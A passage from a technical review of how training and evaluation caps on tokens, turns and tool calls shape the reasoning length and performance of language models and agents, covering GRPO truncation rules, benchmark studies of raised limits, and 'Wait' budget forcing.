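| Stronger KL penalty | 32.4% | 70.1% | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Harder problems (Nemotron-RL-Math-v2) | 43.3% | 54.6% | +34.2 | −24.2 |

Each row comes from a single training run, and the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 5 to 11 points either side of each accuracy, so differences of two or three points between rows mean little. The gap of about 21 points between standard GRPO and forced answers at 64K is much harder to attribute to chance.

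Masking leaves truncated rollouts out of the update. In the example above, the long rollouts would no longer have a negative advantage, so training would not directly make them less likely. It would not make them more likely either, because the three that would have been correct never finished. How strongly training favours short rollouts as a group depends on whether the masked rollouts count towards the average reward. If they still count as zeros, the four short rollouts keep their average advantage of +0.58. If only the short rollouts count, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training no longer favours short rollouts as a group. In both cases, the only successes that training can reinforce are the two short ones.

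Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that masking is not enough, because the masked model was still 19.1 points below the base model at 64K. But it kept more of the benefit of a larger budget than the standard model did, gaining 21.4 points between 8K and 64K while the standard model gained 6.1. The 8K limit was therefore still cutting off at least a fifth of the masked model's answers, as expected if training had not penalized it for exceeding the limit.

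The overlength penalty comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It grows from 0 to −1 over the last 512 tokens before the cap, so a rollout that reaches the cap without an answer scores −1 instead of 0. In the example, the group's mean falls to −0.25 and its standard deviation rises to 0.83. A wrong short answer now scores above the mean and has an advantage of +0.30, so training rewards stopping in time even when the answer is wrong. The run with this penalty had the largest loss at 64K of any in the table.

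With forced answers, the training software closes the reasoning of a truncated rollout, inserts the beginning of an answer and gives the model up to 120 more tokens to complete it. A long rollout can then earn a reward if the model has already worked out the answer. Forcing answers removed nearly all of the loss at 64K, but also the gain at 8K. The 8K test gave no credit for unfinished answers, and training had given this model no incentive to finish before the cap. Much of the gain in the other runs therefore seems to come from learning to finish in time, which also lowers their accuracy at 64K.

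Length normalization affects how strongly an update acts on each token. Standard GRPO divides a rollout's update by the rollout's own length, so each token in a correct 2,000-token answer gets four times the weight of a token in a correct 8,000-token answer. Tokens in long failures likewise get less weight than tokens in short ones. Dr. GRPO, a variant, divides by a fixed number, which here is the training cap. Switching to it barely changed the results. This fits the example, because changing the normalization doesn't change the signs of the advantages.

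The KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its base model. It subtracts from the training objective a weighted measure of how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). A weight of 0.001 made almost no difference. A weight of 0.01 cut the loss at 64K from 22.3 points to 8.6, but also reduced the gain at 8K from 41.3 points to 23.2.

How much a model lost also depends on the test budget. At 16K, twice the training cap, the standard model scored 56.5%, well ahead of the base model's 34.2%. At 32K, it was 8.9 points behind the base model, which scored 65.4%. The model with the stronger KL penalty scored 69.4% at 32K and the one trained on easier problems scored 70.6%, both slightly above the base model. These two models may therefore have lost nothing at budgets up to four times the training cap.

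### Short examples without reinforcement learning

Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested whether the effect requires reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of the base model to imitate its own correct answers, each on a different set of examples. In the first set, the model had finished naturally within 4K tokens. For the second, they took rollouts that ran longer than 4K, cut the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, made the model answer, and kept those it answered correctly. Both copies trained for the same number of steps.

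The model trained on naturally short examples scored 1.4 points below the base model at 8K and 4.3 points above it at 64K, so it kept its ability to use a larger budget. The model trained on cut examples gained 9.3 points at 8K but lost 38.4 at 64K, a larger loss than in any reinforcement learning run. Imitating reasoning that stops before it is complete is therefore enough to cause the damage, even without GRPO.

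Zavidnyi and colleagues say that the two sets differ only in whether the reasoning ends naturally, but they probably also differ in difficulty. The base model almost never finishes an AIME problem within 4K tokens, so its naturally short answers must come mostly from easier problems. Imitating those answers may teach a model little that is new about hard problems, which would explain why the model trained on them hardly changed on AIME at any budget. A fairer comparison would use the same problems for both the reasoning that ends naturally and the reasoning that is cut off.

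A similar experiment with search agents had a different result. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B to imitate successful searches by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They trained one agent on searches with fewer than ten tool calls and another on searches with ten or more, then tested both with 32K tokens of context. An agent that ran out of context had to answer with what it had.

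| Benchmark | Training examples | Accuracy | Average calls | Ran out of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Under 10 calls | 2.8% | 8.8 | 5% |
| BrowseComp | 10 calls or more | 7.1% | 37.1 | 80% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | Under 10 calls | 5.9% | 4.0 | 3% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 10 calls or more | 15.6% | 33.1 | 71% |
| WebWalkerQA | Under 10 calls | 36.2% | 5.6 | 2% |
| WebWalkerQA | 10 calls or more | 47.2% | 24.1 | 33% |

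The agent trained on short searches stopped before its context was full in at least 95% of its runs, even on BrowseComp, where nearly all its answers were wrong. The agent trained on long searches searched far more and was more accurate on all three benchmarks, but it often continued until its context was full. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a small proportion of short examples to the long ones to limit this.

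No cap cut off any of the short searches, so naturally short examples were associated with early stopping here, unlike in the mathematics experiment. This may be because the mathematics model could already reason at length and was trained to imitate its own answers, whereas Qwen3-14B had little skill at long searches to begin with. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-14B without any examples to imitate, and it averaged 9.7 calls on BrowseComp, close to the 8.8 averaged by the agent trained on short searches. The short examples may have failed to teach long searching without making the agent search less than it otherwise would.

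The sets also differ in other ways. Short searches usually come from easier questions, and the set of short searches was probably smaller, since the average search in the data had about 20 calls.

### Training under a cap can also lengthen runs

A cap does not favour short rollouts if longer ones still fit under it and succeed more often. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MTA-Agent*, used reinforcement learning to train agents that answer questions about images by searching the web, with a cap of six turns. Before training, 32% of the runs on their test sets stopped after one turn and another 30% after two, and the average was 2.27 turns. After training, the average was 4.28 turns, and the largest group of runs, 32%, reached the limit of six. (The paper's conclusion gives a rise from 1.76 to 3.62 turns. These figures probably refer to MMSearch, one of the six test sets, since the introduction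 reports 1.76 for that benchmark.)

The extra turns also followed a more regular pattern. The share of runs with at least one web search rose from 72% to 99%, and the share with a reverse image search from 55% to 79%. The larger model's average accuracy over the six test sets rose from 40.85% to 54.63%.

The same arithmetic explains how this can happen. When a rollout reaches the sixth turn, the agent writes a final answer from what it has found so far, so a rollout that reaches the limit can still be correct. Suppose one of four short rollouts is correct and three of four long ones are. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct rollout gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1. The short rollouts average −0.5 and the long ones +0.5, so training moves the model towards the cap.

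Peng and colleagues tested the agent with the same six-turn limit as in training, so their results do not show whether it would have used a seventh turn. About a third of its runs reached the limit, so a higher limit could have made a real difference.

### How agent trainers score runs that hit the limit

Developers of agents use several of the rules that Zavidnyi and colleagues compared. Mini-o3, the image-inspecting model, masks runs that exceed its turn limit, and AdaTurn makes the agent answer on its last permitted turn. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train coding agents with a cap of 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, and give a score of zero to any run that uses up either. They also end a run immediately and score it zero if the agent repeats a tool call or writes one in an invalid format. An agent can earn a reward only if it explicitly submits its work.

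These rules are also meant to keep training from reinforcing malformed calls. Software around an agent often helps it past a malformed call, for example by returning a hint. If the run then succeeds, training reinforces the malformed call too. In a test on only 160 tasks, a training recipe without these rules collapsed within 11 passes through the tasks. With them, the agent improved steadily to a success rate of 74.5%, but that run also began to collapse after 42 passes, and Liu and colleagues had to add stricter format checks.

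However, the rule for runs that hit the limit is the same as in standard GRPO, so it carries the same risk of favouring short runs if many successful ones need more than 100 turns. In later training, Liu and colleagues lowered the reward for invalid runs to −1. If invalid runs include those that hit the limit, an agent that submits a wrong patch now scores higher than one still working when its turns run out, much as with the overlength penalty.

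Long runs can also drop out of training for a reason unrelated to their score. In the Arctic-SWE system, agents keep working while the trainer updates the model, and the system discards runs that began too many updates ago. A group enters training only when all its runs have finished, so one slow run can get the whole group discarded. Uneven distribution of work between the machines made this worse, and better scheduling reduced discards from 27 runs per update to 0.8. Before that change, the system was probably discarding long runs more often than short ones, which would have had an effect similar to masking. Liu and colleagues evaluated their agents with the same limits as in training, so it is unknown whether this affected how the agents use a larger budget.

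*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018), which predates language-model agents, distinguishes two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input, because the best action depends on it. If the limit exists only for convenience in training, the algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the agent would have earned by continuing, rather than treat the cut-off as the end of the task.

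If an agent will have a higher step limit in deployment, reaching the training cap is not a real failure, but a score of zero treats it as one. GRPO cannot correct this directly by scoring an unfinished rollout at its estimated value, because it does not compute that estimate. Forcing the model to answer at the cap is a rough substitute. The resulting score reflects what the work so far is worth if the model has to stop, which may be much less than if it could continue.

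### Does the truncation rate decide the outcome?

If truncation during training causes the damage, training on problems that rarely reach the cap should do less harm. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this by keeping the 8K cap and changing the training problems. They used GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and Nemotron-RL-Math-v2, whose problems are harder than those in DeepScaleR.

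| Training problems | Base model's answers cut off at 8K | Median length in tokens | Solved by base model at 64K | Loss on AIME at 64K after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24% | 3,744 | 92% | 6.8 points |
| DeepScaleR | 79% | 19,056 | 77% | 22.3 points |
| Nemotron-RL-Math-v2 | 99% | 60,879 | 31% | 24.2 points |

Losses are larger when the cap truncates more answers, including when two caps are compared on the same problems. A 1K-token cap cut off 95.0% of the AIME answers of one base model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, and a 2K cap cut off 74.4%. Training on DeepScaleR with the 1K cap lowered the model's score at 16K by 25.4 points, and training with the 2K cap lowered it by 13.1.

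The rise from 79% to 99% added only 1.9 points to the loss, well within the noise, so the relationship is not proportional. Perhaps the effect levels off once nearly all rewarded successes are short.

A smaller loss may also mean that training changed the model less. The base model already solves most GSM8K problems, so many groups of eight must have been entirely correct and provided no training signal. The stronger KL penalty reduced the loss with the same problems and cap, which supports this explanation. In the table of training changes, the six runs that gained at least 29 points at 8K all lost at least 19 at 64K, while the two that gained 11.6 and 23.2 lost less than 9. The gain at 8K therefore predicts the loss at 64K about as well as the truncation rate does.

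The main evidence against this alternative is the model trained to imitate truncated reasoning. It gained only 9.3 points at 8K but lost more at 64K than any other model, so a large loss at 64K does not require a large gain at 8K. The truncation hypothesis would predict this loss, because all of the model's training examples contained truncated reasoning.

How the trainer scores truncated rollouts matters at least as much as how many there are. With the same problems, cap and base model, the loss at 64K ranged from 1.6 points with forced answers to 28.8 points with the overlength penalty.

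The results for agents fit the hypothesis less well. The search agents of Zhao and colleagues gained nothing from more turns, even though most of them rarely reached their cap, and InfoAgent's short examples had not been cut off. In MTA-Agent, runs grew longer under a cap of only six turns. The CANOPY agent does fit the hypothesis, since it trained under a loose cap and gained from a larger budget.

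The length of the rewarded rollouts, relative to the model's usual length, may explain more of these results. A tight cap that gives truncated rollouts a score of zero rewards only rollouts shorter than the model's usual ones. If the model is instead forced to answer at the cap, long rollouts can also earn a reward. MTA-Agent's training rewarded rollouts longer than the model's usual ones. Zavidnyi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own experiments, but this explanation is still after the fact. A direct test would keep the problems and the cap fixed and let a random share of the truncated rollouts run to completion before scoring them.

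Zavidnyi and colleagues point out that their measurements cannot show whether a capped model represents the cap in some form or has merely come to prefer shorter answers. The model that imitated cut reasoning does not seem to have learned a fixed stopping point. All its training examples stopped reasoning by 4,096 tokens, yet its accuracy rose from 18.5% with an 8K budget to 40.4% with a 64K budget, so it must often have reasoned well past the length it was trained on.

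## What happens when the limit is raised on finished agents?

Many studies raise the step limit on a model that someone else has already trained. They show how much a larger budget helps that model, but not how its training cap affected the result, because most developers don't publish their caps and the studies don't compare the model with a copy trained under a different cap.

When the limit is raised, some agents don't use the extra steps because they were already stopping before the old limit, some use them and do no better, and some improve. The truncation rate at the old limit helps tell these cases apart, because it is an upper bound on the gain for any agent that doesn't know its limit.

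### Agents that stop before the limit

Liu and colleagues tested their standard search agent, which is not told how many tool calls it can make, on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp. They ran it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, under three limits on calls to each tool.

| Model | Limit | Accuracy | Average searches | Questions that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
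| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 9.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 12.4% | 13.95 | 0.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 9.0% | 22.77 | 42.81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 9.7% | 28.88 | 14.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 10.0% | 29.93 | 2.60% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely needed more than 30 steps. Raising its limit to 100 added 2.1 points out of a possible 9.2.

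Part of the 2.1-point gain may be chance. The three runs at 100 calls had a spread of 1.2 points around their average. If runs at 30 calls vary as much, the gain is about 1.5 to 2 standard errors, depending on whether the 10.5% comes from one run or three. The gain also looks a little too large to come entirely from the extra searches. If it did, the agent went on to solve almost a quarter of the questions on which it had hit the limit, nearly twice its accuracy on the whole set, even though questions that take more than 30 searches are presumably harder than average.

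According to Liu and colleagues, the agent stops because it believes it has a sufficient answer or is stuck, even though its context still has room. About 87% of its answers were wrong even with 100 calls allowed, so it usually stopped too soon or gave up. Longer searches can help on these questions, since DeepMiner kept improving on them up to 100 calls.

Liu and colleagues found the same plateau in customer-service conversations. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses a shop's tools. It succeeded 59.0% of the time whether the limit was 30 or 50 calls. The average number of calls and the cost were also identical at the two limits, so probably no conversation reached 30 calls.

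Raising the limit from 10 calls to 30 increased the agent's success rate from 47.8% to 59.0%, although the average number of calls rose only from 6.29 to 6.59. A limit that interrupts a minority of runs shortly before they finish can thus lower the success rate by many points, and a slightly higher limit recovers them.

An agent can also stop before the limit because it has finished the work. *World Distillation for Scalable Device Control Benchmarking* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SynthDCB, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated devices in a home, a car or a phone. Some tasks set a goal for the environment, such as cooling a bedroom to 22 °C by 10 p.m. The simulation continues after the agent stops, so the room can still reach that temperature.

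The benchmark normally allows 20 turns. To test this limit, the researchers took 180 tasks with 259 such goals and five of the strongest models, and continued the 83 runs that the limit had cut off to at most 50 turns. Continuing these runs avoids the chance variation that would come from rerunning every task.

The three GPT models gained 0.13 percentage points each, the DeepSeek model gained 3.1 and the Gemini model gained 14.7. In the main evaluation, the GPT models attempted each task three times and the other two models attempted it once. If the number of attempts was the same here, each GPT model reached one more goal in 777 attempts, while DeepSeek reached 8 more and Gemini 38 more in 259 attempts each.

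Unlike the search agent, which gave up early, the GPT models often carried on after they had done enough to succeed. Zhu and colleagues scored the runs at turn 10 in two ways. One counted goals only in runs the agent had already ended, and the other stopped every run at that point and let the simulation play out. The second gave success rates 19.0 to 44.8 points higher, because it also counted runs in which the agent had done enough but had not stopped.

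More turns would not fix most of the remaining failures either. About three quarters of GPT-6.1 Sol's and GPT-6 Astra's failures across the whole benchmark came from misunderstanding the request or coordinating its parts badly.

The Gemini result is a reason not to use the same limit for all models. Gemini 3.8 Flash already had the highest score on the full benchmark, 88.8% with 20 turns, and it was presumably the Gemini model that gained most from extra turns. The limit was holding it back but hardly affected its competitors.

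### Agents that use the extra steps without doing better

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same BrowseComp questions. It hit the limit of 30 searches on 42.8% of them, so a higher limit could have added up to 42.8 points. With a limit of 100 calls, it made about seven more searches per question, but its accuracy rose by only 1.0 point. (Another table in the paper gives its accuracy at 100 calls as 9.7%, which would make the gain 0.7.) Early stopping can't explain the small gain, because the agent searched more when the limit was raised.

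Luo, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of steps more widely in *UltraHorizon* (2025). Their agents run experiments to discover hidden rules in three environments. The first is a grid where five letters affect the score in unknown ways, the second transforms sequences of letters, and the third is a genetics laboratory for an organism with three sets of chromosomes. At the end, the agent describes the rules, and another language model grades the description.

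They tested GLM-4.5, an open model, with 25 to 150 steps in the first two environments and 25 to 125 in the laboratory, running each setting 32 times. The agent could not submit until it had completed all its steps.

In the grid, the average score peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In the sequence environment, it stayed low, peaking at 4.08 with 75 steps. In the laboratory, the agent did best with 25 steps and worse with more.

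The decline in the grid is weak evidence. Each correct rule is worth 20 points, so the drop of 0.74 is less than a twentieth of a rule per run. If most runs scored 0 or 20, the standard error of each average would be about 1.7 points, more than twice the drop. But the lack of a substantial gain is informative, because the agent took up to six times as many steps and still found less than half a rule on average.

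Luo and colleagues conclude that too much information overwhelms the agent, but the agent may instead have had too little. The software kept at most 200 messages and 128K tokens of context, and deleted the oldest messages when a run exceeded either limit. The full record averaged about 209,000 tokens in the longest laboratory runs, and the agent made about 252 tool calls in the longest grid runs, so these runs must have lost the results of early experiments.

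The remedy they propose would help in either case. When the history nears the context limit, the software clears everything except the initial instructions and prompts the agent to reread its notes. They report that this made longer runs more effective.

Memory isn't the only difficulty. In a version of the grid with one hidden rule and no limit on experiments, GLM-4.5 scored 34.4% of the available points, so it failed most of the time even with little to keep track of. With five rules it scored 5.6%. The percentage would have stayed the same if each rule were as easy to find among five as alone, so having more to keep track of also hurt.

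Luo and colleagues also let five models decide when to stop. In the sequence environment, Qwen3-235B went from about 99 tool calls to 25 and lost 6.44 points, apparently because it stopped too early. In the laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 went from about 71 calls to 12 and scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in the grid and the laboratory when it could choose, and Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the fixed number of steps had been too small. But by their own counts, it made fewer tool calls in both environments when it was free to continue.

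Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found plateaus and declines in performance on more familiar tasks. They combined 496 tasks from seven benchmarks of search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and gave agents the tools for all seven at once. They set a series of context budgets, or lengths of accumulated history, and forced five models to keep working until they reached each one. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the software replaced that action with an instruction to continue.

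Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, at a point that depended on the model and the type of task. Some fluctuated or declined from the start. Li and colleagues found that agents often solved a task at one budget and failed the same task at a larger one.

They give two reasons for these reversals. One is that a growing history interferes with the agent's reasoning, so it fails to preserve a correct answer. The other is chance, because every budget began with a fresh run, and an agent may take a different path each time. The experiment can't fully separate the two. Saving the agent's answer at each budget within a single run would show whether it had the right answer and then abandoned it.

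Chance also makes it hard to find the point where gains end. Li and colleagues compare the same tasks at successive budgets and compute a lower confidence bound on the average gain. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once at each budget, and a fifth of them change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between two budgets. The standard error of the average gain is then about 4.5 points, and a one-sided test at the 95% level would miss a real gain of 5 points more often than not. The four task types have between 75 and 189 tasks each, so there may still be modest gains where some results appear to plateau.

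This experiment also differs from raising a limit because it removes the agent's choice to stop. An agent that could stop might have submitted its correct answer and kept it. The results therefore show what happens when an agent uses a larger budget, but not how much of that budget it would choose to use.

The clearest example of wasted steps comes from May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*. They did train their own agents, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to solve tasks by writing Python code. In the main task, the agent inspects items to learn their hidden values and weights, then tries to choose the most valuable set within a weight limit. The score is the chosen set's value as a fraction of the best possible value.

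During training, the variables in the agent's code survived from one turn to the next. In one test, the software erased them after every turn. Each turn allowed at most 25 tool calls, as in training, and each run allowed 40 turns, so the agent could make up to 1,000 calls on a task that needs about 50 observations. It scored 0.07, compared with 0.66 when its variables survived.

The agent used all its turns in 23 of 25 runs, so more turns could have raised its score by at most 0.92, almost the whole scale. But when May and colleagues quadrupled the number of turns, the score stayed near zero.

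The agent averaged 681 inspections per run but saw only 25.7 different items, so 96% of its inspections were repeats. In a typical turn, it started inspecting the whole list of items, ran out of calls partway, lost the record it had built, and started again from the top.

Another limit, the number of calls allowed per turn, made most of the difference. When May and colleagues raised it from 25 to 80, the agent could inspect all the items and choose among them in a single turn, and its score rose to 0.61. It still used 4.4 times as many tokens as the agent whose variables persisted, because it kept rebuilding its record.

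In another test, the software preserved the variables that would otherwise have been lost when the limit interrupted a turn. This closed only 17% of the gap in scores, and the agent restarted its inspections as often as before. It had learned to complete a list in one go but not to resume an interrupted one, and more turns are useful only if the agent can continue from where it stopped.

### Agents that keep gaining

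Raising a limit can have a large effect when it interrupts many runs that are making progress. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 36.8% of the tasks with a limit of 50 tool calls, 53.2% with a limit of 60 and 63.0% with a limit of 70. It used an average of 46.0 calls per task under the lowest limit and 53.6 under the highest, so fewer than eight extra calls per task, on average, raised the share solved by 26.2 percentage points.

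With 500 tasks, the standard error of each percentage is about 2 points, so a gain of this size can't be due to chance. At least 26% of the runs must have hit the limit of 50 calls. Most of these runs probably needed only a few more calls to finish, so the steep rise is weak evidence of how the agent would use hundreds more.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tested models with much larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity for six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The budgets count all the tokens a model reads and writes over a run, so they are far larger than the context. When the context exceeded 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier turns with a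 summary written by the model.

The table compares the typical budget in published evaluations with the largest budget in this study. Where the typical budget is a range, the table shows the upper end. The gain is in points, averaged over the models, and the last column divides it by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Tested budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
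|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64K | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (long software tasks) | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16K | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that agents have little left to gain on the two software benchmarks beyond typical budgets. On TerminalBench, the gain was small mostly because the budget rose by only 37%. Relative to the size of the increase, it was close to the gain on FrontierMath, though the trend might not hold for a tenfold increase. The FrontierMath result is itself uncertain, because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

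AISI's summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, gives a much larger figure for the gains on the software benchmarks, where performance rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The two figures are compatible because the summary starts from a much lower budget, and most of the improvement came before the upper end of the typical range.

AISI also tested agents on 71 cybersecurity exercises with up to 50 million tokens each. The ten models ranged from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if it gains at least 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. All ten models met this criterion at the largest budget, but it is easy to meet. With 71 exercises and five attempts at each, two additional successes in the second half of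 the budget would be enough.

The size of the overall effect is more convincing. The agents solved about 8% of the exercises only after using 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours for the most capable models.

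A low limit can hide an ability altogether. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a computer network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 100 million, three of the five models tested were still completing more of its 32 stages when the budget ran out. Mythos Preview had levelled off by then, at a high average but short of the full 32. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had also levelled off, probably because the later stages were too hard for it.

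A later study, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), found that the benefit of a larger budget depends on the type of security work. It tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, by taking finished runs and checking which successes would have remained under a lower budget, so chance differences between runs could not affect the comparison. On Cybench, a set of offensive hacking challenges, success rose with the budget, though by very different amounts for different models. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark where agents investigate an attack from recorded evidence, extra spending and tool calls brought no meaningful improvement. Opus 4.8 had the best defensive score while spending less than some of the other models.

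Even if an agent's scores keep rising during a long run, several short attempts might use the same budget better. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two approaches on four open-ended benchmarks, using Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The baseline is the best of several attempts from scratch. The paper rates each submission on the Elo scale used in chess by comparing it with other submissions.

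The paper proves that the baseline's rating rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation. A short argument shows why. Suppose one side makes k attempts and the other makes m, all equally likely to be the best. The best of the k attempts then wins with probability k/(k + m). The Elo scale assigns a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) to a rating advantage of D points. Setting the two equal gives

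D = 400 × log₁₀(k/m)

Every doubling of the number of attempts therefore adds about 120 points. One long run is worth choosing over fresh starts only if the agent improves faster than this by building on its earlier work. After the software had summarized their context a few times, the two coding agents improved no faster than this baseline, and often more slowly.

This result doesn't conflict with AISI's rising curves. A curve can keep rising with the logarithm of the budget even if spending the same number of tokens on fresh attempts would have achieved as much. But to benefit from fresh attempts, a user needs a way to pick the best one, which they may not have.

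### Why the results differ

Different scoring rules partly explain why some studies found declines while AISI's curves rose. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per run and counted a run as successful from the first correct one. Under this rule, a curve can never fall, even if the agent later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Li and colleagues and Luo and colleagues instead graded what the agent had at the end.

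McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters in the runs where agents received no feedback on their answers. When they counted only the first or the last submission, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then made it worse. It did not fall on SWE-bench Pro, because the models kept their correct answers.

In half of the runs, the software also gave the agent feedback on whether each answer was correct. A larger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Users can rarely provide such feedback, so the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use. Even that figure applies only if someone can recognize the correct answer among several.

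AISI suggests that larger budgets help most where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes. An agent that writes software can run the tests, and one that attacks a server can see whether it got in. The flat results fit this account fairly well. An agent that answers a medical question or guesses at an obscure fact on the web gets no clear sign when it is wrong, so it has little reason to continue and may not improve if it does.

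Longer tasks also need larger budgets, however good the agent is. For each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would need. Token use rose almost in proportion to the human time. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and a one-hour task took millions, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

Something besides the budget also limits agents on long tasks. If the budget were the only limit, the near-proportional relationship implies that 20 times as many tokens should extend the time horizon about 20 times or more. For the leading models, it grew about sevenfold. The comparison is loose because the relationship is based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens, while the time horizon requires an 80% success rate.

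How an agent's context is handled affects whether it can reach a large budget and what information it still has by then. Summaries allowed AISI's agents to use tens of millions of tokens, while GLM-4.5 simply lost its oldest messages in *UltraHorizon*. But the slowdown of Claude Code and Codex began after the first few summaries, so summaries probably lose useful information too. May and colleagues' agents show that keeping the information may not be enough if the agent hasn't learned to resume an interrupted task.

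Models also differ under identical conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped on questions where Gemini 2.5 Flash kept searching, and neither gained much. In the AISI tests, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off on FrontierMath at lower budgets, while later models mostly continued to improve. McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations and report that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks, and did so more reliably on all but HealthBench.

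Developers may have trained the newer models on longer rollouts, which would help explain why they benefit more from large budgets. Better general ability would have the same effect, since a stronger model is more likely to succeed at the long tasks that a low limit cuts off. Without published training caps, these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

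## Does adding "Wait" make longer reasoning useful?

The simplest way to keep a reasoning model from stopping before it has used its budget is to replace the marker that ends its reasoning with "Wait". In some tests this raised accuracy by a few points, mostly with the first few insertions. In others it had no effect or lowered accuracy. When Zavidnyi and colleagues tried it on a model trained under a tight token cap, the model's reasoning became about 50% longer, but its math accuracy did not change.

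### How budget forcing works

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this technique and called it budget forcing. It shortens or lengthens the reasoning by controlling when the marker that ends it appears.

To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the end marker at a token limit, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", as in the forced answers of Zavidnyi and colleagues. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker when the model is about to write it and appends "Wait" instead. The model then continues as if it had written the word itself, and the software can repeat this the next time the model is about to stop. In one example, a model is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". It counts two and is about to stop, but after "Wait" is appended, it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

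Muennighoff and colleagues tested budget forcing on s1-32B, which they made by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate 1,000 examples of reasoning by one of Google's Gemini models. They started with about 59,000 questions, removed those that were badly formatted or that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and sampled from the rest across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning. Only 53.6% of the final examples had correct answers. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. It involved no reinforcement learning, so it did not penalize the model for exceeding a length cap.

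On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition (AIME24), s1-32B scored 50.0% without budget forcing and 56.7% with it. Accuracy levelled off at six insertions of "Wait", with an average of about 7,300 tokens of reasoning. Suppressing the stop too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop.

The gain is two problems, from 15 to 17. If only two answers changed, and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, both would improve a quarter of the time. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different words by blocking the model's first two attempts to stop and adding a word each time.

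| What the software did at the first two stops | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model stop | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Blocked the stop, added nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Added "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Added "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| Added "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem. The comparison with adding nothing is more informative, because the model then solved 14 fewer of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH500 than it did with "Wait". A model that has just concluded its reasoning apparently needs a prompt to reconsider and may drift without one.

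Adding "Wait" did not improve the score on MATH500. The paper's main results show that budget forcing raised it from 92.6% to 93.0%, but the score was already 93.0% with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no "Wait". The gain therefore came from the limit, the other part of budget forcing, which makes a model answer when it is stuck in an endless loop.

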